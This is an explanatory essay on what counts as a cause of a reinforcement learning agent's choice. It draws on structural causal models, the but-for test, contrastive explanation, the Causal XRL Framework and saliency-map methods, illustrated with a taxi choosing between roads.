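# What counts as a cause in explaining the decisions of reinforcement learning agents

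## How a reinforcement learning agent chooses, and what it means to cause a choice

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a way of training a computer program by trial and error. The program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives rewards and penalties, and gradually shifts toward behaviour that earns more reward over time. Researchers have applied RL to games, robotics, driving and medical treatment. Most current systems store what the agent has learned in a neural network, which is a very long list of numbers. An engineer who can print out all of these numbers may still not know why a self-driving car braked.

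Explainable reinforcement learning is the field that tries to answer such questions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviewed more than 250 papers and found no consensus even on how to sort them. One earlier survey groups methods by whether they explain a choice by features of the agent's situation, by its training and environment, or by its long-term behaviour. Another splits them into explanations from perception and explanations from action. Part of the difficulty is that an explanation of a choice usually names a cause of it, and people can reasonably differ about which things are causes. Identifying the causes of a particular agent's choice requires an account of how the agent gets from its situation to an action, and a test for causation.

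### State, action, reward and return

At each step, an RL agent receives the current state, described by features such as position or speed, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and a reward function, usually written by the designer, scores the step with a single number. The agent's policy is the rule that maps states to actions. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this is much like classification, where a program maps input features to a label. But a classifier learns from examples labeled with the right answer, while an RL agent has to find out which actions lead to reward, which may come many steps later.

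For that reason the agent's target is the return: the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. In the notation of Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the return from step t is

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + γ³rₜ₊₃ + …

This is the same as Gₜ = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁, the current reward plus the discounted return from the next step. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent has a slight incentive to reach rewards sooner. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. Discounting also keeps the sum finite in a task that never ends. Murphy also interprets 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step.

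The same action can lead to different next states, so the return depends partly on chance, and agents work with averages. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. An agent with good Q-values can simply take the action with the highest one.

### A taxi with two roads

Take a taxi with a passenger aboard and two ways to the destination. The short road is icy. It costs 4 minutes and carries a 2% chance of a crash, which the designer counts as a loss of 400 minutes, so the expected loss is 0.02 × 400 = 8 minutes. The long road is clear and costs 10 minutes, with no crash risk. The taxi scores each road as

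score = −(minutes) − (safety weight) × (expected crash loss)

The safety weight is a preference weight: it fixes how much one objective, safety, counts against another, speed. Here it is 0.5.

| Road | Minutes | Expected crash loss | Score at weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, icy | 4 | 8 | −4 − 0.5 × 8 = −8 |
| Long, clear | 10 | 0 | −10 |

The taxi takes the short road, by a margin of 2.

In RL terms, each score is a Q-value, without discounting because the trip is so short. The −8 is an average that no single trip produces. On the short road, 98 trips in 100 score −4 and the other 2 score −204, which is −4 for the minutes and −200 for the weighted crash. Negative scores are normal. Work on planning usually minimises cost where RL maximises reward, and *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that flipping the sign turns one problem into the other.

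### Does the agent compute values when it acts?

Unlike the taxi in the table, which appears to work out and compare two scores at the junction, many RL agents choose without scoring their options. A value-based method learns Q-values and picks the action with the largest one. A policy-based method adjusts the policy directly and need not estimate the value of any action. The policy is often a network that takes the state as input and outputs an action. Actor-critic methods combine the two approaches. During training, one network (the critic) estimates values, which are used to improve a second network (the actor, which is the policy).

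*Parallel Heuristic Search as Inference for Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Models* (2025) describes discarding the critic after training as standard practice, and proposes keeping it to guide a search at run time. *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping* (2025), which used RL to produce a controller for an observatory, gives a practical reason for discarding it. Only the policy has to run in real time, so the critic can be much larger and can even use information that the working controller never gets. Citing the critic's Q-values to explain such a system's action means citing numbers that were not computed when it acted. Those values still helped cause the action, but earlier, by shaping the policy during training.

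Suppose one taxi multiplies and compares at every junction. A second taxi runs a network trained on the same scores, and the network outputs "short" when the sensors report conditions like these. The two taxis could make the same choices on every trip.

Some agents do more than the first taxi when they choose. MuZero, a game-playing program, searches through possible futures in a learned model of its environment before each move. Researchers call agents model-based if they have an explicit model like this and model-free if they don't, but model-free networks can do more than react. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a model-free network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets in which one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. They trained simple classifiers to predict, from the network's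 internal activity, which way it would later push a box from each square. Together, these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. By altering that activity, the researchers could steer the agent into a different plan. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced the plans in a network of the same design to particular channels. By editing the channels for box and agent movement, they got the network to take a different action of their choosing about 88% of the time.

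Studies of other networks have reached different conclusions. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) examined a transformer agent that learns new mazes as it goes, and concluded that it decides without using value gradients or path planning. The researchers could decode a reliable value estimate only within two or three steps of the reward. We therefore need experiments on a particular agent to establish whether it weighs consequences when it acts, because the label on its training method doesn't settle this.

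### Structural causal models and interventions

The Sokoban experiments follow a simple logic, which is to reach in, change something and see whether the action changes. A structural causal model makes this exact. It is a set of variables with equations that say how each depends on the others. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, splits the variables into exogenous ones, whose values come from outside the model, and endogenous ones, which the equations ultimately determine from the exogenous ones. For the taxi that computes its scores, the weather, the traffic and the designer's decisions are exogenous. They fix the minutes, the crash risk and the safety weight, and three further steps lead to the action:

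- expected crash loss = crash risk × 400
- short score = −(short minutes) − weight × expected crash loss, and long score = −(long minutes)
- action = "short" if the short score is higher, otherwise "long"

*Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) explains that any RL decision problem can be rewritten in this form, with the state, action and reward at each step as variables and all the randomness moved into exogenous noise.

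An intervention sets a variable by hand. The modeller replaces that variable's equation with a chosen value and leaves every other equation alone. This is different from looking up the occasions on which the variable happened to have that value. Deng and colleagues give the example of scurvy, where the health of the sailors who happened to eat fruit is a different quantity from the health of all sailors if everyone had to eat fruit. The same problem could arise with the taxi's logbook. Suppose cold weather ices the short road and also brings out snowploughs that slow the long one. The long road is then also slow on the icy days in the log, so those records combine two influences on the choice. Setting the ice by hand, with the long road left as it was, isolates the effect of the ice.

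### The but-for test

Given a model, the simplest way to test whether a factor caused an outcome is to check whether the outcome would have happened without it. Lawyers call this the but-for test. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Bostock v. Clayton Cty* (2020), described it as changing one thing at a time to see if the outcome changes, and noted that events often have several but-for causes. The taxi's choice of the short road has several. If the crash risk had been 4%, the short road would have scored −12 and the taxi would have taken the long road. It would also have taken the long road if that road had taken 7 minutes, for a score of −7, or if the safety weight had been 1 (the choice flips somewhere between 0.5 and 1).

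The test needs an alternative value to try, and the result can depend heavily on which one is chosen. At a crash risk of 2.5%, the short road still has the higher value, −9 against −10. In Halpern's formal statement, a factor passes if some alternative value, however remote, would have prevented the outcome. This condition is easy to meet, so a passenger learns rather little from "the crash risk was a cause" without also being told how far the risk would have had to change.

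The test can also miss causes. For example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it otherwise. The test therefore fails to count Suzy's throw as a cause, even though it broke the bottle. Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* gives a more elaborate definition of actual cause to handle backup causes like Billy's throw. Even under that definition, the same factor can be a cause in one causal model and not in another, as *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) points out.

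The two taxis show how much a causal explanation depends on the causal model. If the safety weight is raised to 1 just before the junction, the first taxi computes −12 for the short road and −10 for the long one, and takes the long one. The second taxi still takes the short road, because its network was fixed during training and doesn't use the weight at the junction. In the second taxi's model, the weight affects the training, the training determines the network, and the network produces the action, so changing the weight can change the action only if it is done before training.

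In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) call an intervention pre-policy if it comes before the agent settles on its policy, and post-policy if it comes after, when the agent can no longer adapt. Their example is a mouse in the middle of three icy squares. It slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right nine times in ten, so going right gets the cheese with probability 0.7 and going left with probability 0.3. If the cheese is mostly on the left over many trials, a mouse that learns will switch sides. If the cheese is moved in a single trial, after the habit has formed, the mouse still goes right. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a trained RL policy is in general not an agent by their definition, because it will not adapt when its actions start to have different effects, but that the policy together with its training process is an agent.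 The explanation "It took the short road because safety counts for only half" may be true of both taxis, but a test at the junction could confirm it only for the first taxi.

### Fixing the event, and the contrast

Explaining a cause requires specifying its effect, and "the taxi's behaviour" is too vague. Saulières separates what a method explains (a whole policy, a sequence of steps or a single action) from how it explains it. "Why does this taxi favour icy shortcuts?" is about a policy, while "Why did it take the short road this morning?" is about one action, and the two can have different answers. What is being explained is also distinct from the factors that explain it. In causal modelling, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation*, causes and effects are both usually values of variables, so no variable is inherently a cause. The turn onto the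 icy road is the effect when we ask why the taxi turned, but if the taxi crashes, the turn becomes part of the explanation for the crash.

Even a question about a single action can be ambiguous. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, starts from a finding in philosophy and psychology that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than something else. What happened is the fact, and the alternative, which people often leave unstated, is the foil. The bank robber Willie Sutton supposedly told a journalist that he robbed banks because that was where the money was. This is an excellent answer to why he robbed banks rather than other places, but it doesn't explain why he robbed anything.

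A foil shortens the list of causes. In one of Miller's examples, a program identifies arthropods from five features and labels an image "bee". All five features are causes of the label, because changing any one of them would spoil the match. If the question is why the program chose "bee" rather than the foil "fly", only the stinger and the four wings explain the choice, because the program's table also gives a fly six legs, five eyes, and compound eyes. This principle comes from the philosopher Peter Lipton, whose Difference Condition requires an explanation to cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the history of the foil's failure to occur.

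The same is true in the taxi example. Suppose both roads end at one bridge, where a queue adds 3 minutes, and the taxi can also refuse the fare for a fixed score of −12. The short road now scores −11 and the long road −13, so the taxi still takes the short road. The queue passes the but-for test, since with a 5-minute queue the short road would score −13 and the taxi would refuse the fare. But the queue doesn't explain why the taxi took the short road rather than the long one, because it adds the same time to both and their scores differ by 2 however long it is. If the question is why the taxi took the short road rather than refusing the fare, the queue is relevant and the length of the long road is not.

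The philosopher Temple argued that contrast adds nothing, because "why P rather than Q?" means the same as "why P and not Q?" Lipton replied that answering the second question takes far more, since it requires a full explanation of P and another of Q's absence. The bee example supports Lipton, because someone who knows only the number of wings can explain why the label was "bee" rather than "fly" without being able to give the label's full cause.

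Miller also allows the contrast to be something that actually happened on another occasion, as in "why the short road today but the long road yesterday?" In the original two-road example, if yesterday's crash risk was 4% and nothing else differed, the change in risk fully explains the change in choice. The safety weight was a but-for cause of the choice on each day, but it explains none of the difference because it was 0.5 both times.

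## Why an agent's choice may have causes beyond its current input

Researchers developed most methods for explaining machine learning with classifiers in mind. A classifier maps an input to a label, so these methods look for the causes of the label among the features of the input. Researchers have also applied them to RL agents, since a policy maps features to an output too. Gajcin and Dusparic give as examples saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output, and LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each feature contributed. They object that these explanations cover only the current state. The choice may also have resulted from the agent's goal, its plan or an outside event, which a saliency map does not show.

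This objection holds for some designs of agent and needs rewording for others.

### Four differences from classification

Gajcin and Dusparic illustrate their argument with a gridworld, a small board on which the agent moves one square at a time. The agent has to pick up a key of any colour and open the lock of the same colour. Some squares are ice, and stepping on one carries a small chance of a large penalty. A user sees the agent move right and asks why.

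An agent might go to the blue lock because it picked up the blue key earlier. A classifier's decisions can't be explained this way, because its developers assume that its examples are independent, so one loan application has no bearing on the next. An agent's states depend on each other, because where it is and which key it holds result from what it did before.

It might also answer that the blue lock lies to the right, several moves away. Unlike a classifier, which makes one prediction, an agent carries out a sequence of steps, so the causes of its decision "can be in its past or the future", according to the paper.

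The agent might also move right because it prefers speed to safety. Moving right is the fastest way to the lock, but it crosses a dangerous square of ice. Someone who studied only the board could not discover this preference. Gajcin and Dusparic conclude that explanations of agents need more kinds of component than explanations of classifiers, which need only input features and model parameters.

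RL agents also differ from classifiers in having no natural training set. Many methods for explaining classifiers search the training data for a realistic alternative, such as a similar loan application that succeeded. A researcher can imitate this by running the agent and collecting the states it visits. But if the agent always pursues goal A in a certain state, the collection will contain no case of it pursuing goal B there. The search then cannot find the explanation "had it been pursuing B, it would have gone left", even if that is true.

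This last difference affects how to search for an explanation, while the others affect which explanations are possible. Gajcin's doctoral thesis, *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), gives a shorter list of differences: sequential execution, chance, and the wider range of explanation types. The thesis still treats goals, objectives, events and expectations as possible causes, but its algorithms vary only state features and it leaves the rest to future work.

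### The Causal XRL Framework

The list of possible causes comes from *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz, 2021). The paper adapts a psychological model of how people explain each other's behaviour into the Causal XRL (explainable reinforcement learning) Framework, a diagram with five kinds of cause, plus the action and the outcome.

| Kind of cause | What it covers | Example for a taxi |
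|---|---|---|
| Perception | The state as the agent receives it, with anything it infers from it | The sensors report ice |
| Goal | The end the agent is pursuing at the moment | Deliver this passenger |
| Disposition | A temporary internal condition that affects which goal or objective it pursues | The crash risk has passed a safety threshold |
| Event | A change the agent did not bring about | A lorry blocks the short road |
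| Expectation | Laws, customs and rules that others expect the agent to respect | Taxis give way to snowploughs |

Arrows run from expectation and perception to disposition, then to goal, action and outcome. Events can lead to an outcome directly, as when a wheel slips. They can also change the agent's disposition, goal or action, and Dazeley and colleagues want an explanation to be able to trace that path too. A company rule about winter driving and a report of ice might together switch the taxi into a cautious mode. Its goal would then change from arriving quickly to arriving safely, so it would take the long road.

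Gajcin and Dusparic equate disposition with a preference among objectives, such as the taxi's safety weight. Dazeley and colleagues use the term for something more changeable, such as a simulated emotion. One method they cite, Q-steering, shows how a disposition could be a real quantity inside an agent. The agent pursues one objective while the pressure to attend to another often builds, until the agent switches.

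Most research needs much less than the full diagram, so Dazeley and colleagues also give a simplified version in which perception leads to action and action leads to outcome. They reason that a standard RL agent has one preset goal, which no disposition or expectation can change, and that it does not model events outside its control. Explanations at this level describe a reaction and attribute no intention to the agent.

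The simplified diagram shows the arrow from perception to action as a dotted line because the full framework has no such arrow. An ordinary policy network, however, maps the state directly to an action. The longer route through disposition and goal comes from how people explain each other's behavior. Dazeley and colleagues say that the lines in the psychological model do not necessarily show the full and direct sequence of causes. Their framework is therefore best read as a set of hypotheses about any particular agent. An agent may have nothing inside it that corresponds to "disposition", and a user given an explanation in those terms could not tell.

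### Five things to vary and three things to explain

Gajcin and Dusparic use the five kinds of cause to build a table of counterfactual explanations. The rows list what might have been different: the state features, the goal, the preferred objective, an event or an expectation. The columns list what the agent might then have chosen differently: an action, a plan or a whole policy. Each of the fifteen cells contains a sentence such as "had the agent followed a different goal, it would have chosen a different plan". They include plans and policies because people rarely care about single actions. A passenger is more likely to ask why a car took a particular route than why it changed its steering angle slightly.

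The example for goal and plan is a taxi that takes an oddly long route with a passenger on board. Listing its sensor readings at each corner would not reassure the passenger. The taxi instead explains that it is on its way to collect someone else, and that it would have taken the shorter route if its goal had been to deliver the current passenger.

The cell for objective and action gives the example of a car that fails to slow down in a critical situation and hits the vehicle in front. Had it preferred safety to speed, it would have braked. The effect to be explained is the failure to brake, and the collision is a further effect. In the thesis, Gajcin makes the related point that telling the user a lower speed would have prevented a crash informs them about the road, but does not explain why the agent kept its speed up.

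The example of an event and a plan as causes is a car that takes a detour but would have taken the shorter road if nothing had blocked it.

The policy column is harder to interpret because a policy already specifies an action for every state. If the road is icy today and dry tomorrow, the same policy may well produce different actions. One cell in effect describes an agent that would have chosen a different policy if the state features had been different. This makes sense for an agent that stores several policies, say one for winter and one for summer, and switches between them. For most agents, a different policy would require different training.

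The objective row has a similar ambiguity. Gajcin and Dusparic phrase the condition as the agent preferring a different objective "in state s", which suggests changing the preference at the moment of choice. But many agents have no preference that anyone could change at that moment. A developer could instead retrain the agent with different weights on its objectives, but that would test a different claim.

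### What the current state screens off

Take an agent with a fixed policy that uses only the current state. Write sₜ for the state at step t, θ (theta) for the numbers in the policy network, and uₜ for any random draw the policy makes. The action is then

aₜ = π(sₜ, uₜ; θ)

and nothing else appears on the right-hand side. If a researcher sets the state by hand and leaves the network and the random draw alone, the action will be the same whatever the agent did earlier, whatever reward function the designer used and wherever the agent ends up. Statisticians say that the state *screens off* the agent's history. With the policy fixed, someone who knows the current state cannot predict the action any better by also learning how the agent got there.

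The agent's history is still a cause of its choice. Someone who pushes the first domino in a row causes the last one to fall, even though the last one is struck only by its neighbour. In the gridworld, if the agent had picked up the red key instead, it would now be holding that key and heading for the red lock, so picking up the blue key passes the but-for test. But picking up the blue key affects the move only because the agent now holds it. If a programmer had placed the key in the agent's possession directly, the agent would still have moved right. Picking up the key and holding it are successive steps in one causal chain. A feature-based explanation that cites only the held key therefore leaves out how the agent got it, but does not miss an independent influence on the move.

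This assumes that the policy's input includes the key. If the input shows only the board, and the board doesn't show what the agent is carrying, a policy without memory would behave the same way with either key. The plausible explanation "because I picked up the blue key" would then be false. A researcher can test whether the key affects the agent's choice by swapping it and leaving the visible board unchanged.

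An outside event can affect an agent's choice by changing the state the agent observes. If a lorry blocks the short road and the taxi's map shows the blockage, the taxi may take the long road. If the lorry is around a bend and nothing reports it, the taxi turns onto the short road as usual, and the lorry causes the delay without affecting the choice.

The reward function does not appear in the equation for the action, but it helped shape the policy's parameters, θ, during training. It is therefore an indirect cause of the action, as picking up the key is. It acts through the policy, while past events in the current episode act through the state.

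Stated this way, the contrast with classifiers is weaker than it first appears, because a classifier's predictions also have causes beyond its current input. A bank's classifier would have approved different loans if the bank had trained it on different records. If the reward function counts as a cause of the taxi's turn, old loan records count as a cause of today's refusal. In AIhub's interview *Counterfactual explanations for reinforcement learning* (2022), Gajcin says that in supervised learning "input features are considered the only causes of a prediction". This is a convention about which causes to mention, and Dazeley and colleagues note that some explanations of classifiers do cite training examples. Even the simplest RL agent still differs from a classifier because its earlier actions helped to produce its current input, whereas a loan applicant's income does not depend on what the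 classifier decided about the previous applicant.

### Causes at the moment of choice and causes in training

Other agents' choices depend on more than the current state. A designer can supply a goal or a preference weight as an extra input, and the agent may have a memory or plan as it acts. Each of these adds causes at the moment of choice, though not always the ones a user would expect.

In the taxi example, the short road scores −4 − 8w, where w is the safety weight, and the long road scores −10, so the better choice changes at w = 0.75. A designer could train a network on trips with many different safety weights, giving it the current weight along with the sensor readings. If the network learns well, it will output "short" at 0.7 and "long" at 0.8. The weight is then a cause of the choice at the junction, even though the network never calculates a score. But if the weight input had stayed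 at 0.5 throughout training, training would not have taught the network how to use it, and changing it later might do nothing.

A goal can be an input in the same way, which partly solves the problem of the missing training set. A researcher can input the state of interest together with goal B and see which action the agent outputs, without having to find an occasion when the agent pursued goal B in that state. The result is less reliable if the combination is unlike anything in the agent's training, because a network will output some action for any input.

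With memory, the equation becomes aₜ = π(oₜ, mₜ, uₜ; θ), where oₜ is the current input and mₜ is what the agent has stored from earlier steps. Suppose that ten minutes ago the taxi received a warning that the crash risk on the short road had risen to 4%, and nothing at the junction shows the higher risk. A taxi that stored the warning and learned to use it takes the long road, since the short one now scores −12, while a taxi without memory takes the short road. The warning acts through the stored numbers, which are present when the taxi chooses, but a saliency map of the sensor readings would not show it. This is the clearest case of a cause beyond the current input, though it is harder to place in the Causal XRL Framework, where Dazeley and colleagues count an agent's internal estimate of its situation as part of perception.

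When an agent plans, its forecasts are among the causes of its choice. A taxi that simulates two possible trips before it turns will choose differently if someone edits the crash risk in its internal model. The weight that the designer gave to safety may not be a cause at that moment, because the planner may judge the simulated trips by a copy of that weight stored during training. Changing the designer's setting would not change the copy.

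The table shows what happens if the designer raises the weight from 0.5 to 1 just before the junction. The first two rows describe the taxis from the previous section.

| Taxi | What it uses at the junction | Road it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Computes both scores | Sensor readings and current weight | Long |
| Fixed network | Sensor readings | Short |
| Network with the weight as an input | Sensor readings and current weight | Long, if it learned to use the weight |
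| Planner with a stored weight | Sensor readings, forecasts and the old weight | Short |

The designer changes the weight at the same moment in every row, so timing alone does not explain the different results. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) distinguishes pre-policy interventions, which an agent can adapt to, from post-policy ones, which it cannot. Kenton and colleagues took this distinction from the paper while it was still forthcoming. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends it to cases where each agent decides based on the interventions visible to it. This fits the taxis better, since the new weight is visible to the taxis in only two of the rows.

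For a taxi with a fixed network, the weight still explains why the policy is as it is. Kenton and colleagues provide a way to separate the two claims. They divide the variables in a causal model into object-level variables, such as the action and the position in one episode, and mechanism variables, which fix how each object-level variable depends on the others. The agent's decision rule is a mechanism variable. Changing an object-level variable is a post-policy intervention, and changing a mechanism variable is a pre-policy intervention. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* uses the same division to represent both kinds of intervention in one model.

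Kenton and colleagues give the example of a thermostat whose heater someone has altered so that it cools the room. The existing thermostat behaves as before, but its designers would probably have built it differently if they had known about the change. The explanation "It switches on in the cold because that warms the room" is therefore true of the design process but not of the thermostat itself, in the sense that only the designers would have responded to a change in the heater.

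A training cause can act in stages. In one analysis of actor-critic learning, the critic's estimates adapt to the way actions change the state, and the actor adapts only to the critic. If the roads in a city change, a taxi that learns this way will change its driving because its critic changed first.

Testing a claim about training takes a lot of computation. To find out whether the safety weight is why a network taxi takes icy roads, a developer has to retrain it with a different weight and compare the results. Two training runs with identical settings can produce different policies, so the comparison needs several runs with each weight. The developer also has to place the retrained taxi at the junction by hand, in the same state as the original, because a more cautious taxi might otherwise avoid the junction altogether.

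Some agents keep learning while in use. Changing such an agent's reward function today does not affect the choice it is making now but may affect a similar choice next month.

The distinction has practical consequences for the car that failed to brake. "Had it preferred safety, it would have slowed down" could mean that the car has a setting that someone left too low. It could also mean that a different car, trained with different priorities, would have slowed down. Someone can correct a setting before the next trip, but a car with a fixed network needs retraining, and the developer then has to check what else the retraining changed.

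### How a goal in the future can explain a present action

The blue lock raises a separate problem, because the agent moves right before it opens the lock and may never open it. If someone removed the lock just after the move, the agent would never reach its goal, but it would still have moved right. Opening the lock cannot have caused the move if it never happened. The actual cause was already in place when the agent moved, and was the same whether or not the agent later succeeded.

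Several things could cause the agent to move right. It may be responding to the lock's current position, which is part of the state. It may receive "blue lock" as a goal input. It may have formed a plan, as the Sokoban network in the previous section did, and that plan would exist inside the network before the agent carried it out. Or the cause may be its training, if moving right from this square with the blue key led to reward often enough to shape the policy.

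If an agent's choice is caused only by its training history, the word "goal" may mislead. Dazeley and colleagues write that without a model of its environment, an RL agent essentially learns "a habit, rather than a goal". They add that the difference is trivial for most applications, because there is only one goal and the habit achieves it. But if a researcher moves the blue lock to the left side of the board, an agent that responds to the lock's position will go left, while an agent with a habit will keep going right. Dazeley and colleagues also argue that explaining an agent's choice of goal is fairly meaningless if it had only one to choose from, and that goal explanations need agents with several goals.

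Kenton and colleagues cite the idea that agents let later events shape earlier ones by acting on a model of the future. This doesn't require backward causation, because the model exists in the present. Similar reasoning applies to their own diagrams. Within one episode of their example, the mouse's decision affects its position, which affects whether it gets the cheese. Between the mechanism variables, an arrow runs the other way, from the usual location of the cheese to the mouse's decision rule. This arrow doesn't represent an effect going back in time, because the usual location holds across trials and the mouse learned it from earlier ones.

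They also use these arrows to separate what an agent is after from what it merely uses. A mouse that learns will adapt its decision rule if the ice becomes more slippery. If the experimenters then make the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse no longer has any reason to adapt to the ice, which shows that it valued its position only as a means to the cheese. A test like this gives "the goal is the cheese" a definite causal meaning, but it requires the mouse to have the opportunity to learn about each change, so it can't show what a frozen policy is after.

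Some philosophers explain an action by its future goal but deny that the explanation is causal. Scott Sehon defends this view, which Stoutland (2007) discusses in *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation*. When Joan goes to the kitchen to get a glass of wine, Sehon thinks the explanation cites the future state her behaviour aims at, not an earlier state that caused it. To establish which of two goals her action served, he asks whether she would still have gone if going had achieved one goal but harmed the other. The same method works on a taxi that always heads for a hotel with a charging point outside. Moving the charging point across town would help show whether the taxi was aiming for the hotel or the charging point.

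Sehon's view offers limited help with RL agents because he reserves irreducible explanations by purpose for creatures that have values and direct their behaviour rationally. He excludes heat-seeking missiles and wasps because he thinks an ordinary causal explanation is enough for them, and it seems to be enough for a small gridworld policy too. Stoutland also objects that stating someone's aim may only describe the action. For example, "she was waving" describes what she meant by moving her arm, but she may have waved because a friend waved first. Similarly, "the agent is heading for the blue lock" usefully describes a series of moves and helps predict the next few, but it does not explain what makes the agent head there.

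### Whether expectations correspond to anything in the agent

Of the five kinds of cause, expectations are the hardest to find in an actual agent. Dazeley and colleagues count laws, military rules of engagement, ethical guidelines and business rules as expectations, as well as less formal norms such as keeping out of the way of a doctor rushing through an emergency ward. Gajcin gives the example of a robot that holds a door for someone instead of hurrying through to finish its task. An observer who knows only the robot's main task would find either behaviour puzzling until someone cited the norm.

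But an explanation can be helpful without naming a variable that the agent uses. A designer could get a hospital robot to keep clear of doctors in several ways. Adding a penalty to the reward function for being in the way would make the norm a cause in training, much like the taxi's safety weight. A separate program could block certain movements while the robot is running. The norm could also be part of the input, as a marked lane on the robot's map or, for an agent that takes instructions in words, as a written rule. In each design, the norm becomes either something else on the list or a rule outside the policy, and a researcher would test it by changing the penalty, the blocking program or the input.

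Dazeley and colleagues have a more demanding idea of expectations. They say that an agent needs to explain its behaviour in terms of expectations only if it actively maintains a model of what others expect of it, and that RL could do this only by adding "secondary systems". They mention navigation systems with some social awareness, such as those that avoid pedestrians and crowds, but in 2021 they knew of no research on explaining such systems' behaviour in this way.

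An agent with this kind of model would have a variable that represents the expectation, and we could test whether that variable affects its decisions. For example, we could tell the robot that the staff on one ward no longer mind if it crosses in front of them, keep its task and surroundings the same, and see whether it changes its route. A robot that learned to keep clear of staff because it was penalized in training has no variable for this information, so it would still wait by the wall even if the staff no longer minded.

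## Features of the current state as causes

Perception is the easiest to test of the five kinds of cause in the Causal XRL Framework. Every policy takes some description of the state as input, so a researcher who can run the policy can change a feature and see whether the action changes. Saliency maps show where in the input a change matters, Shapley values measure each feature's contribution, and counterfactual states show an altered state in which the agent would act differently. As with the but-for test, the results depend heavily on what the researcher replaces the feature with.

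### How a saliency map works

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made saliency maps for agents that play Atari video games from the screen image. They blur a small patch of the current frame, run the network on the original and blurred frames, and measure how much the output changes. They repeat this for patches across the image and colour each one by its score:

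S = ½ ‖π(original) − π(blurred)‖²

Here π stands for the network's raw action scores, before it converts them into probabilities. A second map does the same for the critic's value estimate. The method uses blurring because covering a patch with a grey square would add new edges and colours. Blurring the ball in Pong only makes the agent less certain where the ball is.

These agents also have a memory, but the method blurs only the current frame. While a Pong agent lined up its winning shot, its own paddle was salient but the ball was not. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a precise routine against a predictable opponent. But an agent that remembered the ball's path from earlier frames might also not need to see the ball in the current one.

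In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) object that such maps pick up changes unrelated to the action being explained. In one chess position, the program Stockfish moves a bishop to b6, trapping Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but earlier methods highlight it because removing it changes the value of the whole position. One of these methods also highlights a black pawn whose removal would improve a different bishop move.

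Their method, SARFA, has two requirements. Specificity means that removing the feature should hurt the chosen action relative to the others. Relevance means that it should not disturb how the other actions compare among themselves. For each feature, the method works as follows:

1. Remove or blur the feature and get the agent's Q-values again.
2. Convert the Q-values before and after into shares that add up to 1. An action's share is exp(Q) divided by the sum of exp(Q) over all actions. Call the drop in the chosen action's share Δp.
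3. Leave out the chosen action and compute the shares of the remaining actions, before and after. Measure the difference between these two sets of shares with D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and set K = 1/(1 + D). K is 1 if nothing changed and approaches 0 as the change grows.
4. Score the feature as 2KΔp/(K + Δp), the harmonic mean, which is low if either K or Δp is low.

Suppose an agent driving a taxi scores the short road at −8, the long road at −10 and refusing the fare at −12, and a researcher hides one input at a time from it.

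| Hidden input | New scores (short, long, refuse) | Δp | K | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | −11, −13, −15 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sign saying the short road is open | −14, −10, −12 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Notice of a charge for refusing fares | −8, −10, −6 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.46 |

The clock, like White's queen, affects every option equally and gets no credit. The notice gets half as much credit as the sign. But without the notice the taxi would have refused the fare, so it passes the but-for test and is the natural answer to "why did it take the short road rather than refuse?" SARFA's relevance requirement is a rule about which causes to mention, and it suits questions about the merits of the chosen action better than questions about why the agent rejected a particular alternative.

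To evaluate SARFA, Puri and colleagues asked three strong players to mark the important pieces in 100 chess puzzles, and SARFA's maps matched their choices better than earlier maps did. They also gave puzzles to 40 players, who solved 72% with SARFA's maps, 57% with no map and 41% with maps made using Greydanus and colleagues' method. These results suggest that SARFA highlights pieces that matter to the puzzle, but they do not establish that those pieces made Stockfish choose the move, or show whether SARFA helps people identify an agent's goal.

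### Testing saliency maps against known causes

One way to check a saliency map is to build an agent whose decisions have known causes. Greydanus and colleagues trained agents to copy an expert agent. At the top of each game frame, they added "hint pixels" that encoded the expert's most likely action. Control agents had the same training, but with random values in those pixels. Both groups reached at least human-level scores, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play. The saliency maps differed clearly in all three games, because the agents with useful hints relied on the hint pixels.

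The saliency maps also helped non-experts. Of 31 students who watched one agent of each kind play Breakout, 48% thought the agent using the hints had the more robust strategy. After they saw the maps, only 26% did.

Researchers usually draw bolder conclusions from these maps. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that used saliency maps as evidence. In all 46, researchers took the salient regions to be the agent's focus, and in 40 they also explained the behaviour, but they gave further experimental evidence for only 3. One claim was that an agent in the game Seaquest shot at a diver that it had "misunderstood as an enemy". Atrey and colleagues note that it is unclear what could show this to be false.

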